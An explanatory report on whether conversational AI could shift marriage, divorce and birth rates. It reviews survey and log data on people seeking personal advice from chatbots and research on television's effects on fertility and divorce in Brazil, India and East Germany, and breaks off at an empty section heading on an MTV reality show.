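# Can conversational AI change how many people marry, divorce and have children?

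## What would count as a change, and who asks AI about intimate matters

Conversational AI is software that answers in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use it for homework, recipes and office letters, and some also ask it whether to marry, leave a husband or wife, or have a child. Economists and demographers have long studied whether television (most famously Brazilian soap operas), religious leaders, friends and relatives can sway such decisions. In some cases they found effects large enough to appear in birth or divorce records. Whether chatbots can do the same is a newer question, and there is much less evidence on it.

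The question is also hard to answer, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Most people marry, divorce or have a baby only a few times in their lives, if at all. They tend to hesitate for months or years first, and a birth is recorded another nine months later. Rents, wages, contraception, divorce law and the supply of nurseries also affect the numbers. Births were falling in much of the world long before people used chatbots, so if births fall in a year when chatbot use rises, that is very weak evidence that chatbots caused the fall.

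### Rates, and the problem of timing

The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if she had children at each age at the rate women of that age did in a given year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's births per woman at each age. If 5% of women at each age from 20 to 49 had a baby that year, and nobody else did, the rate would be 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 children per woman. The rate is quick to compute because it combines women of different ages in a single year, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't describe any actual woman's life.

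The simplest marriage and divorce rates count events per 1,000 inhabitants per year, but they can mislead. If fewer people marry, there are eventually fewer couples who could divorce, so the divorce rate per 1,000 inhabitants drops even if each marriage is as likely to end as before. Divorces per 1,000 married couples and marriages per 1,000 unmarried adults are better measures where the data exist.

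A bigger trap is mistaking a change in timing for a lasting change. In a country where every woman has two children, the total fertility rate is 2.0. If a tenth of the couples who would have had a baby one year wait until the next, the rate drops to 1.8, then jumps to 2.2 when the postponed babies arrive on top of the usual ones. Every family still ends up with two children. This is a timing effect, meaning a change in when people marry, part or have children that leaves the final number unchanged. If those couples, and the same share of couples in later years, had instead decided never to have that baby, the rate would have dropped to 1.8 and stayed there.

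In the first year the two cases look identical. Demographers can't tell them apart for certain until the women are in their late forties and their children can be counted, though a rebound in births after a year or two strongly suggests that couples were only waiting. The two cases also overlap, because some couples who only meant to wait end up waiting too long. Divorce has the same problem. An adviser who persuades unhappy couples to separate in 2026 instead of 2028 raises the divorce rate for a while, even though those marriages would have ended anyway.

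### How to look for a cause

The ideal test would give a randomly chosen half of the population some new influence and withhold it from the rest. Researchers can rarely do that with television or religion, so they look for a natural experiment, meaning an event outside people's control that exposes some and not others, so that the two groups can be compared. Suppose a television signal reaches Town A but a hill blocks it from Town B. The numbers here are invented, and give births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 49:

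| | Year 1: no signal anywhere | Year 2: signal in Town A only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Town B | 76 | 72 | −4 |

A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change over time in the unexposed place from the change in the exposed place. The figure fell by 10 in Town A and by 4 in Town B, so the estimated effect of television is −6. This treats the change in Town B as the change Town A would have had without the signal. Looking only at Town A would overstate the effect as a fall of 10, and comparing the towns only in Year 2 would understate it as a gap of 2.

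That last step is an assumption, and the whole method depends on it. Researchers call it parallel trends, the assumption that exposed and unexposed places would have changed alike without the exposure. Nobody can prove it, because nobody can observe Town A in Year 2 without television. The hill helps because its location doesn't depend on residents' family plans. If the broadcaster had picked Town A because it was getting richer, births there might have been falling faster anyway.

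Researchers can run a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist. They might repeat the calculation for Year 0 and Year 1, before the signal came. The result should be close to zero. If it is −5, births in Town A were already falling, and the −6 is probably not due to television. Researchers might also look at births in the first few months after the signal arrived. Those pregnancies had already begun, so an apparent effect on the number of births would point to a fault in the comparison.

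Births also vary by chance. If each town has 5,000 women of these ages, 80 births per 1,000 means 400 babies, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 20 a year, or 4 per 1,000. The calculation combines four such counts, so its chance error is nearly 8 per 1,000, which is more than the supposed effect. Two towns can illustrate the method, but because of this error, serious studies of births need hundreds or thousands of places.

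### Assistants, companions and routes of influence

In this report, an assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that people may also ask for personal advice. A companion chatbot is one designed or used as a friend or romantic partner, such as the role-play service Character.AI. The definition includes use because the same product can serve different purposes. For example, one person may use ChatGPT to draft tax letters, while another gives it a name and a personality and talks to it regularly at bedtime.

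Either kind could affect marriages and births in three ways. It could show people a model of life, as soap operas do when their heroines have one child or none. It could give advice while someone is deciding. Or it could take up time that would go to a partner, or take the partner's place, so that someone who might have looked for a partner doesn't. Television has mostly worked by showing models of life, and friends by both example and advice. Assistants look most relevant to advice, and companion chatbots to replacing partners, which would presumably show up first as fewer couples forming and only later as fewer births. AI may also alter births by changing who has a job and what it pays, as Adserà (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, but that is not influence by conversation.

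### What people say in surveys

All of these routes depend on people bringing such matters to chatbots. In the most directly relevant survey, conducted in the United States in May 2026, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users for Elon University. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), published by the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of online adults as "AI companion users".

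The people given that label mostly use assistants such as ChatGPT, and some also treat the assistant as company. The label does not mean that they have an artificial girlfriend. Respondents qualified if they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. When asked which chatbots they had used, 83% named ChatGPT and 8% named Character.AI.

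Elon University's own summary, *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, contains the survey item closest to births. Among the companion users, 31% had used their bot to explore how to deal with major family issues, "such as whether to have children or where to live". Companion users make up 27% of online adults, so this is about 8% of all online adults. The share who asked about having children must be smaller, but it can't be separated from the share who asked about where to live. Of the companion users, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships.

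The 38% who asked for personal advice are about 10% of online adults. This fits reasonably well with another American poll, by the Pew Research Center. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that 10% of all adults in that poll said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for company. Among adults under 30, the figure for support or advice was 20%. The two polls asked different questions, so the match is partly luck, but about one American adult in ten seems a fair first guess.

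The people most likely to talk to AI about their lives are largely at the ages when people marry, have children and divorce. In the Elon survey, 36% of online adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 counted as companion users, compared with 14% of those over 65.

Younger people appear more likely to turn to AI for advice or companionship. In November 2026 the polling organisation Gallup published a study, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The advice could have been about anything, not only intimate matters. Daily use varied a lot by country, with almost 40% of young Brazilians using AI every day, compared with 20% of young people in the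 United States, Canada and Britain.

Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. Few people in this age group have married or had children yet, so if AI does change what they do, any effect on births will mostly appear in birth registers in the 2030s.

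### What the companies count

AI companies draw their evidence from the conversations themselves, which they sort with automatic classifiers so that no employee has to read them. The companies' figures look much smaller.

The best-documented count is by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. They put 1.9% of messages under "relationships and personal reflection" and another 0.4% under games and role play, and described the share for companionship and social-emotional issues as fairly small. But users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

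Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported something similar in June 2025. People turned to Claude for emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of conversations, and companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. Anthropic counted again in the spring of 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), this time looking for people asking what they should do in their own lives. It found about 38,000 such conversations among 639,000, or 6%. Relationships were the main topic of 12% of those, or about 0.7% of all conversations. The difference between 2.9% and 6% is not evidence of growth, because the later definition includes questions about health, careers and money that the earlier one was not designed to capture.

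OpenAI's newer figures need similar care, because they do not establish a turn towards personal use. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which uses data that the company updated in October 2026, reports that practical advice is now the largest use of ChatGPT, at 28.1% of requests. Advice took first place because writing shrank. Chatterji and colleagues had already found practical guidance at roughly 29% a year or more earlier, and their category includes school tutoring and workout plans.

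A leaked figure suggests a much higher share. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report of November 29, 2026 on an internal OpenAI document. The document put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. That would be around 7% of all conversations, between three and four times the published 1.9%. An employee gave the document to the newspaper, and OpenAI has not issued the figure as an official statistic. "Interpersonal problems" presumably also covers conflicts with bosses, parents and flatmates, but the gap is wide enough that 1.9% looks more like a minimum than a best estimate.

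### Why the two pictures differ

Much of the disagreement arises because surveys count people and logs count messages. Chatterji and colleagues reported 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user per week and roughly 670 over six months. If a woman who sends that many messages spends one evening asking ChatGPT whether to leave her husband, and sends 13 messages about it, she counts as a "yes" in a survey like Elon's, but 1.9% of her messages in the logs are about her relationship.

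So OpenAI would see the published 1.9% if every user had one such evening every six months, or if 2% of users, sending messages at the average rate, talked about nothing else. A share of messages doesn't distinguish between these cases, which have very different implications for marriages and births. People don't decide to divorce in proportion to how many messages they send, and one conversation in the right week might matter more than a year of chat. The number of people who have such conversations is therefore more useful here, even though it comes from self-reports and loosely worded questions.

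The classifiers can also miss intimate matters. OpenAI's assigns each message one of 24 topics and puts drafting a personal message under writing, so a request for help with a text breaking up with a boyfriend may count only as writing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (independent of OpenAI's paper of the same title), could read the conversations themselves because 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated their complete ChatGPT histories. One of the two researchers read 100 conversations per country, selected from those in which users mostly expressed feelings or reflections. Nearly all also contained a request about the private matter being discussed. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there.

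The donated histories also suggest that people open up as they get used to the product. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared users' first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart, and found that the expressive share of conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points. By the end, it was about a fifth in every country. The donors did paid online piecework and were willing to sell their chat histories, so the share may differ among other users. This selection less easily explains the rise, because the study compared the same people over time.

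The companies' counts leave out some conversations. OpenAI's researchers excluded users who gave their age as under 18, were not logged in, or had refused to let the company train on their messages, along with every deleted chat. People probably delete chats about affairs and pregnancies more often than chats about recipes, though nobody has shown how large the difference is.

A subject's low share of conversations also means less than it seems to, because people ask AI about so many things. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations shared by an American panel into 28 subjects. Even the largest, health, accounted for only one conversation in ten.

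Better counting would narrow the range, but it would not show whether the conversations change what people do. Anthropic's researchers say they cannot measure from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In their sample, 22% of the people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. If a man asks Claude whether to propose and gets the same advice his sister would otherwise have given him, he has used AI for an intimate decision without changing the marriage rate.

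## Brazilian soap operas, family size and divorce

The best-known evidence that entertainment can change how many children people have comes from Brazil. The country's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 4.4 in 1980 and 2.3 in 2000, and no government programme explains the fall. The military regime that ruled from 1964 to 1985 cared more about populating remote border regions than about family planning, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for a time.

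Meanwhile, the share of Brazilian households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991. In the evenings, people of all classes watched soap operas called novelas, nearly all made by one network, Rede Globo. A typical novela drew 60 to 80 million viewers. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, the economists La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) estimated how births changed when Globo's signal arrived. Their 2008 working paper of the same title has slightly different estimates but the same main findings.

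### How Globo spread

Globo began broadcasting in 1965. Brazil's military government wanted a national network to help hold the huge country together, so it subsidised credit for television sets and made Globo its partner. Globo gave the researchers the location, starting year and range of each transmitter, which they used to work out when the signal reached each of 3,659 areas. Each area was a municipality, or a group of municipalities if boundaries had changed between censuses. Four areas had the signal in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991.

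Because the signal spread gradually, the researchers could use difference-in-differences. Their model for areas has this form:

births per woman = area constant + year constant + β × signal + effects of other factors + error

The area constant accounts for anything permanent about a place, such as an isolated location. The year constant accounts for changes that affected the whole country at once. "Signal" is 1 if the area receives Globo that year and 0 if it doesn't, so β is the estimated effect of Globo. The other factors include schooling, wealth, marriage, religion, women's ages and the number of doctors and nurses.

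The estimate is wrong if Globo tended to arrive where births were about to fall faster anyway, which is a real concern because the network reached the most developed parts of Brazil first. La Ferrara and colleagues reply that politicians handed out broadcasting licences as favours. General João Figueiredo, president from 1979 to 1985, had sole control over who received them. Under the civilian José Sarney, the government gave many licences to companies linked to congressmen, who later voted to lengthen the presidential term from four years to five.

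A congressman's vote has no obvious connection with how fast births were falling in his district, so the role of patronage makes parallel trends more plausible. It doesn't prove them, because patronage was only one factor, and Globo, as a commercial company, also had good reason to want wealthy viewers.

### Heroines without children

The researchers also analysed 115 novelas that Globo aired at 7 and 8 pm between 1965 and 1999. Among main female characters under 50, 72% had no children, 21% had one, and none had four or more. Of those who were married, 41% had no children. In 1970, the average Brazilian woman in her early forties had given birth 6.4 times.

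The families in novelas were small partly because a novela usually follows four or five of them, and the audience would lose track if each had six children. The plots did not openly promote family planning. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015) point out in *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media* that lower fertility was a by-product of the novelas' success and never a goal in their design.

Viewers may still have learned to associate small families with wealth and happiness. La Ferrara and colleagues describe a 1994 focus group in which women from middle- and lower-class backgrounds used pictures to put together a typical television family and an ordinary one. The television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary ones were poor, had more children and looked unhappy.

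### What happened to births

In the same census year, women in areas with Globo had had 0.30 fewer live births on average than women in areas without it. About nine tenths of that gap reflected the kinds of places that got Globo early. When La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with itself over time, the gap shrank to 0.027, or 0.030 with the other factors included.

A drop of 0.03 is about 1% of the average of 2.67 live births per woman aged 15 to 49. The estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.059, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a drop twice as large.

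The researchers then looked at individual women. They used a 5% sample of the 1991 census and worked out when each woman had given birth since 1979 from the ages of the children living with her. This gave 2.1 million observations, each covering one woman in one year. To allow for pregnancy, they counted an area as covered only if it had received the signal since at least the previous year. In areas with Globo, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.55 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 9.4%.

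The estimate varied a good deal by age:

| Age | Births per 100 women per year | Estimated change with Globo | Change relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–49 | 9.4 | −0.55 | −6% |
| 15–24 | 9.9 | −0.24 (could be chance) | −2% |
| 25–34 | 13.5 | −0.93 | −7% |
| 35–44 | 5.7 | −0.73 | −13% |

The published estimate for all ages is a little smaller. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the final article, which puts the drop at 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. Another 1.6 years of schooling would make about the same difference.

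The age pattern suggests that women were stopping earlier, not just starting later. In Brazil as a whole, the average woman had had one child by age 24 in both 1970 and 1991, so the age at which women became mothers had barely changed. Among women in their early forties, however, the average number of births fell from 6.4 to 4.9. A pure timing effect is unlikely, because a woman who decides at 38 not to have a fifth child has little time to change her mind, and many Brazilian women had themselves sterilised. In a graph of births in the ten years before and after Globo's arrival, births also stay lower throughout the later decade, when they should have rebounded if couples had only been waiting.

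The effect was largest among women with little schooling. For a woman who had never been to school, the estimated drop in the yearly chance of a birth was 1.4 percentage points. The drop shrank by 0.18 points with each year of schooling, to about 0.6 points at four years and zero between seven and eight. It also shrank with wealth, but less strongly. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that richer and better-educated women already knew about smaller families from print or from people around them, so they learned less from the novelas.

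### Were births already falling faster?

The same graph is the best evidence for parallel trends, because it shows no drop in births before Globo arrived. According to DellaVigna and La Ferrara, the decline in the published version begins exactly one year after Globo's arrival, which is about as soon as a change in behaviour could affect births.

The researchers also ran placebo tests. Areas that didn't have Globo yet but would get it by the next census should show no effect, and the estimate was close to zero, at +0.002 births per woman. But the margin of error is about 0.035 either way, so the test could have missed a pre-existing difference as large as the supposed effect of 0.03. A separate check found no drop in births in areas whose neighbours received the signal, and earlier changes in births didn't predict where Globo would go next.

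The evidence for an effect comes mostly from the yearly data, where the estimate is about four times its standard error and the timing fits. The estimate from the three censuses is only about twice its standard error and would not be very convincing alone.

### How much of Brazil's decline?

Between the 1970 and 1991 censuses, the average number of live births per woman fell from 2.98 to 2.36, or by 0.62. Globo reached 86% of areas by 1991, starting from almost none. Multiplying the effect by the coverage gives 0.03 × 0.86 ≈ 0.026 births per woman, which is about 4% of the fall. (This treats all areas as equally populous, as the census averages do.)

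That figure may be too low, because it counts an area that had received Globo for fifteen years the same as one that had received it for two. In another version of the model, La Ferrara and colleagues estimated that each additional year of coverage lowered the count by 0.01. Their summary statistics imply that the average area had received the signal for no more than about eight years by 1991. Eight years would mean 0.08 fewer births, or 13% of the fall. But the concern about early, developed areas applies more strongly to this version, because those areas had the most years of coverage.

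The published article used yearly births instead. DellaVigna and La Ferrara report its finding that Globo's expansion accounted for about 7% of the fall in the yearly chance of giving birth between 1980 and 1991. A share between 4% and 13% therefore seems reasonable, and 7% is a decent single guess. Even at 13%, almost nine tenths of the decline had other causes. Women's schooling was rising, and more women were using the pill or being sterilised. Contraception may also have been one of the ways novelas reduced births, since a woman who wants fewer children after watching them still needs it.

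Globo reduced yearly births by 5% or 6% but total births by only 1%, because the total includes children born before the signal arrived, while the yearly figure covers only births after it. The summary statistics suggest that covered areas had had the signal for six to eight years on average. At 0.0055 fewer births per woman each year, six years of Globo add up to about 0.033 fewer births per woman. This is close to the 0.03 in the census comparison, so the two estimates agree quite well.

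These figures cover whole areas, including homes without a television. On average over the three censuses, 41% of households owned a television. If only women in those households watched, the effect on each viewer was about 0.03 / 0.41 = 0.07 births. But many people watched at a neighbour's house, which would make the effect per viewer smaller.

### Role models, or any television at all?

A television signal could lower births even if no viewer imitated a heroine. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, distinguishes three ways in which programmes affect behaviour: they can give people new information, change what people want, or take up their time. One way to change what people want is to offer a role model, a person whose life viewers treat as an example to follow or avoid. A smoker who already knows that cigarettes are harmful learns no new fact when a favourite character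 quits, but may still try to copy the character. Brazilian women likewise already knew that small families were possible, but a novela could show them an attractive woman living well with one child or none.

The rival explanation is that couples who watch television in the evening may have less sex, which would reduce births regardless of how many children the characters have. La Ferrara accepts that the main Brazilian result is compatible with either explanation.

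DellaVigna and La Ferrara put the problem of time into a formula. If watching novelas becomes more attractive, the effect on births is proportional to

share of time spent on novelas × (effect of an hour of novelas − average effect of an hour of the activities they replace)

Suppose a young woman used to spend her evenings with sisters who had large families and kept asking when her next baby was due. If she now watches Globo instead, she may have fewer children partly because she hears less from her sisters. The effect of time spent with a chatbot likewise depends on what, or whom, the chatbot replaces.

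Four pieces of evidence favour the content of the novelas, and their quality varies.

The most famous finding concerns children's names. In a random tenth of the areas, the researchers listed the twenty most popular names in each among children born in 1994. The list included the name of a main character from that year's novelas in 33% of the areas with Globo, compared with 8.5% of the areas without it. The 33% is a share of areas, and one match among twenty names was enough for an area to count. People often retell this wrongly. For example, the blog The Great Gender Divergence says that 33% of new parents in areas with Globo named their children after characters.

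Even when reported correctly, the comparison is weak evidence about births. Only 47 of the 366 areas lacked Globo, so 8.5% means four areas. The data cover a single year, so they can't show whether names changed after the signal arrived. The gap also falls from 24 to 18 percentage points in comparisons within the same state. The comparison does show that parents paid attention to the novelas and borrowed names from them, but naming a baby after a character is a much smaller decision than having one child fewer.

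The researchers also examined SBT, the second most popular network, which started in 1981 and relied heavily on Mexican and American programmes. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. In the Inter-American Development Bank's *Brazilian soap operas shown to impact social behaviors*, Chong attributes this to content, arguing that viewers could recognise their own lives in Globo's stories but not in SBT's. If television lowered births only by keeping couples busy in the evening, SBT should have lowered them too.

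The data are too thin for that conclusion. Most areas with SBT already had Globo, and SBT had a much smaller audience. Where Globo was absent, SBT's estimated effect was a drop of 0.40 percentage points in the yearly chance of a birth, not far from Globo's 0.55. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so SBT's effect could have been zero or twice as large as Globo's.

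The comparison by age is better because it uses women in the same places in the same years. La Ferrara and colleagues estimated that Globo's effect was a drop of 0.75 points for women within four years of the age of a leading heroine in the previous year's novelas, and 0.45 points for other women. If television only changed how people spent their evenings, its effect would not obviously depend on the heroine's age. However, Globo had its largest effects on women between 25 and 44, so if heroines were usually in that range, the difference may partly reflect the women's own ages. The heroines' ages varied from year to year, which reduces this problem, but the published tables of the 2008 version do not adjust for it separately.

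Finally, births fell about twice as much, by roughly 0.6 points instead of 0.3, in years after a novela whose heroine moved up in society. These plots aired in some years and not others, so a steady downward trend in births could not easily explain the pattern. More time spent watching might explain it, if stories of success also drew bigger audiences.

Together, these results, mainly the matches by age and plot, make it more likely than not that the heroines had an effect. But La Ferrara and colleagues write that their arguments about content "should be considered only suggestive", since they cannot separate the effect of Globo's programmes from that of Globo's arrival. This uncertainty also matters when applying the result to AI. Tens of millions of Brazilians saw the same heroine on the same evening, while an assistant gives each user a different conversation. The Brazilian results offer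 some evidence about how examples influence people, but almost none about advice.

### Separation and divorce

Among the heroines under 50, only 27% were married, 10% were separated or divorced, and 29% were unfaithful to a partner. In *Television and Divorce*, Chong and La Ferrara (2009) used the 1970, 1980 and 1991 censuses and much the same design to see whether marriages broke up more often after Globo arrived.

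They found that the share of women aged 15 to 49 who were separated or divorced rose slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, according to the Inter-American Development Bank. The Great Gender Divergence puts the average share over these censuses at 2.8%, so the increase is one or two women per 1,000 on top of about 28. That is a relative increase of 4% to 7%, similar in size to the effect on yearly births. The bank compares it with the effect of six more months of schooling.

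The increase was larger in small areas, where the signal reached a larger share of residents, as one would expect if the signal caused it. Chong also reports that the rate rose by an average of 0.1 points when a novela's heroine was divorced or unmarried, and calls this evidence suggestive too.

The data on separation and divorce are weaker than those on births, as the bank acknowledges. A census records whether a woman is separated or divorced on the day of the count, so it misses women who divorced and remarried. Three censuses are also too few to draw a year-by-year graph like the one for births and check whether separations rose only after Globo arrived.

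Another complication is that Brazil legalized divorce only in 1977, between the first two censuses. The year constants remove the law's effect if it was the same everywhere. But couples in developed areas may have used the new law sooner, and those areas also tended to get Globo sooner. The controls for schooling, wealth and other changes help, but they may not capture how quickly people accepted divorce.

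It's also unclear what the extra one or two women per 1,000 represent. Some marriages may have ended that would otherwise have lasted, and others may have ended a few years earlier than they would have anyway. Some women may have separated long before but felt able to tell a census-taker only once novelas had made separation seem less shameful. In that case, television would have affected what people admit rather than whether they stay married.

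### A newer problem with gradual roll-outs

Both studies predate a large body of work on a flaw in the standard method for estimating effects when places get a television signal at different times. The method compares newly covered places partly with places that already have the signal, which can give misleading estimates if the effect grows over time.

Suppose the signal lowers births by 0.2 per 100 women at first and by 0.6 after ten years. One town gets it just before 1980 and another just before 1990. Over the decade, births fall by 0.4 in the early town, as the effect grows, and by 0.2 in the late one. Using the early town as the comparison gives −0.2 − (−0.4) = +0.2, so the signal appears to raise births even though it lowered them in both towns. The standard model averages comparisons like this with valid ones. Roth, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What’s trending in difference-in-differences?*,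 review newer methods that avoid the problem, for instance by comparing newly covered places only with places that don't yet have the signal.

No one appears to have published a re-estimation of either the fertility study or the divorce study using these methods, although La Ferrara and colleagues have made the data for the fertility study available. Re-estimating them would be useful and not very expensive.

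The flaw in the standard method probably causes little error in the estimates for the yearly chance of a birth, which seems to have dropped soon after Globo arrived and then stayed at about the same lower level. However, the graph showing that steady effect also comes from the older kind of model. For total births per woman, the standard method would tend to understate the effect, because each further year of coverage lowers the total a little more. Globo's true share of Brazil's fertility decline could therefore be somewhat above 4%. The newer methods also depend on parallel trends, so they would not help if births were already set to fall faster in the places that Globo reached first.

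## Television in India and Germany, and the dispute over a reality show

Soap operas appear to have lowered births in Brazil, and economists have looked for similar effects of television in Indian villages, communist East Germany and the United States. The Indian and German estimates also suggest that television lowered births, though each depends on very few places. The best-known American estimate, for an MTV reality show, looks doubtful because the show became available to the whole country at once. Estimates of AI's effects could have the same problem, since most chatbots were released that way too.

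### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used a survey that followed 2,700 rural households in 180 villages across Bihar, Haryana, Goa, Tamil Nadu and Delhi. The survey ran from 2001 to 2003, while cable television was spreading through India. Cable was available in 91 of the villages throughout the survey, and 68 still had none when it ended. The other 21 got cable in the second or third year, so the estimates depend on them. Jensen and Oster compared how the same women's answers changed in those 21 villages with how answers changed elsewhere.

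In the year that cable arrived, women became less likely to find it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, became less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and gained more say in household decisions. Some of these changes were as large as the difference associated with five years of schooling. The chance of a pregnancy also fell that year, by about four percentage points. This is about seven times as large as the effect in Brazil, where the yearly chance of a birth fell by 0.55 points, though the two measures aren't quite the same.

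Even if the effect is real, it may not mean that families became smaller. In a 2007 version of the paper, Jensen and Oster attributed the fall in births mainly to longer gaps between children. If women who are having children go from one birth every two and a half years to one every three, their births per year fall by a sixth, even if each woman ends up with as many children as before. The survey covered at most two years after cable arrived in a village, which is far too short to tell whether families ended up smaller.

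In *All You Need is Cable TV?*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the results. Their main doubt about them is that the study had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists. They simulated a thousand surveys with the same mix of villages and found that such a survey would usually miss effects of the size that Jensen and Oster reported. Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy, because only unusually large estimates reach statistical significance, and these are often flukes or exaggerations.

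They also found that cable made almost no difference to the attitudes or autonomy of women who had never been to school, who made up 54% of the sample. In Brazil, by contrast, births fell most among women with the least schooling. Indian women without schooling watched less television, but that can't be the whole explanation, because in villages with cable, 83% of those with a set at home watched at least once a week.

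The article also misdescribed one of the six questions about wife-beating. According to the article, interviewers asked whether a husband may beat his wife if her family fails to hand over expected money or jewellery, but they actually asked about a wife who misuses household money. Without that question, the effect on women's acceptance of beating shrinks by a third and is only marginally significant. The mistake doesn't affect the result on pregnancies. The bigger problem with that result is the small number of villages.

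An estimate for Indonesia is also surprisingly large. *The Impact of the Expansion of Commercial Television Coverage on Fertility* compares Indonesian districts over time and estimates that going from 78% coverage to full coverage reduces births per inhabitant by 6.2%. If the effect is proportional to coverage, going from no commercial television to full coverage would reduce births by 28%, about five times the Brazilian figure. Television alone is unlikely to have such a large effect. The districts where coverage grew fastest were probably also changing in other ways.

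### Western television in East Germany

Geography divided East Germans into those who could watch West German television and those who couldn't, much as an experiment would. West Germany put transmitters close to the border so that East Germans could watch its programmes, and the signal reached most of East Germany, but not the area around Dresden in the south-east or parts of the north-east. Housing was scarce and only about 0.7% of the population moved to another region each year, so people could hardly move to get better reception.

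In *Television and fertility*, Bönisch and Hyll (2022) used these dead spots to study births. East and West German channels showed very different families. The East German state wanted couples to have two or three children, and women in its television series of the 1980s had jobs and about four children. On West German television, most female characters were young and unmarried, and fewer than 8% had any children.

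During the 1960s the East German government tried to stop people from watching Western channels, for instance by campaigning against aerials that pointed west. In May 1973 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, said that everyone could watch them. Bönisch and Hyll therefore compared births before and after that year in eleven districts with Western television and three without, leaving out East Berlin. From 1973 to 1987, Western television lowered births per woman of childbearing age by an estimated 5.6%, close to the 5% or 6% in Brazil. Their estimate ranged from 2.7% to 8.3% depending on which districts they compared.

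They also repeated the analysis as if the change had come in 1967, 1969 or 1971. The estimates were −1.7%, −0.3% and +1.6%, and none differed significantly from zero. That is fairly reassuring, although the margin of error for 1967 is too wide to rule out an earlier divergence of about 5%.

A bigger weakness is that only three districts lacked Western television, so any other difference between them and the rest could produce the same result. In 1962, for example, 42% of young children in the three districts were in childcare, compared with 52% elsewhere in East Germany. If childcare helps couples to have children, births may have fallen less in the three districts partly because childcare there was catching up. Bönisch and Hyll adjust for enrolment and note that the gap had nearly closed by 1972, but they accept that they can't fully rule out differences in regional development with district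 data.

Bönisch and Hyll therefore turned to a survey of about 1,500 women from the winter of 1988–89. Around Dresden, 5% of the women watched Western television daily, compared with 62% elsewhere. The women around Dresden had 0.64 children on average, and the others had 0.51. After adjusting for age, income, marriage and other characteristics, they estimated that watching Western television at least once a week reduced the number of children per woman by 0.13.

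That is a large effect for women who had so few children, but their average age was only 23. Many would have had children later, so the difference could be in timing. Dresden was also the only region in the survey without Western television, so the effect of anything else unusual about Dresden would be attributed to television. Bönisch and Hyll checked whether women elsewhere who never watched Western channels resembled the women of Dresden, and found no significant difference in whether they had children, but there were only about 30 women in that group.

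The Brazilian studies left open whether television lowers births simply by filling couples' evenings, and the German evidence helps with that question. By 1975 more than 80% of East German households had a set, and everyone could receive the state channels. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of television, which makes the content a more likely explanation than the time spent watching. *The Remote Control of Fertility*, which studies Italy's switch to digital television, is more relevant to the question of time. But Western programmes showed a richer way of life as well as childless women, and some couples may have wanted a car more than a third child. East German series may also have raised births among people who could receive only the state channels.

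Hartmann's *Television and family demography* (2024) extended the work to marriage and divorce. Using administrative records and surveys, he found that Western television lowered marriage and birth rates and raised divorce rates, and that the differences persisted 25 years after German reunification. In surveys from the 1980s, the effect appeared mainly among women.

Hartmann agrees with Bönisch and Hyll that Western television reduced births. His results on marriage suggest one way it did so, and Bönisch and Hyll's survey estimate would miss part of that effect because they adjusted for whether women were married. The main difference is how long the effects last. Bönisch and Hyll's data end before the Berlin Wall fell, while Hartmann finds differences long after Dresden could receive the same channels as everyone else. Perhaps television changed what people wanted from family life, and they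 passed this on to their children. But the gap could also have persisted because the regions had always differed for some other reason. Both studies rely on the same dead spots, so such a difference could bias both results.

### How "16 and Pregnant" became a test case

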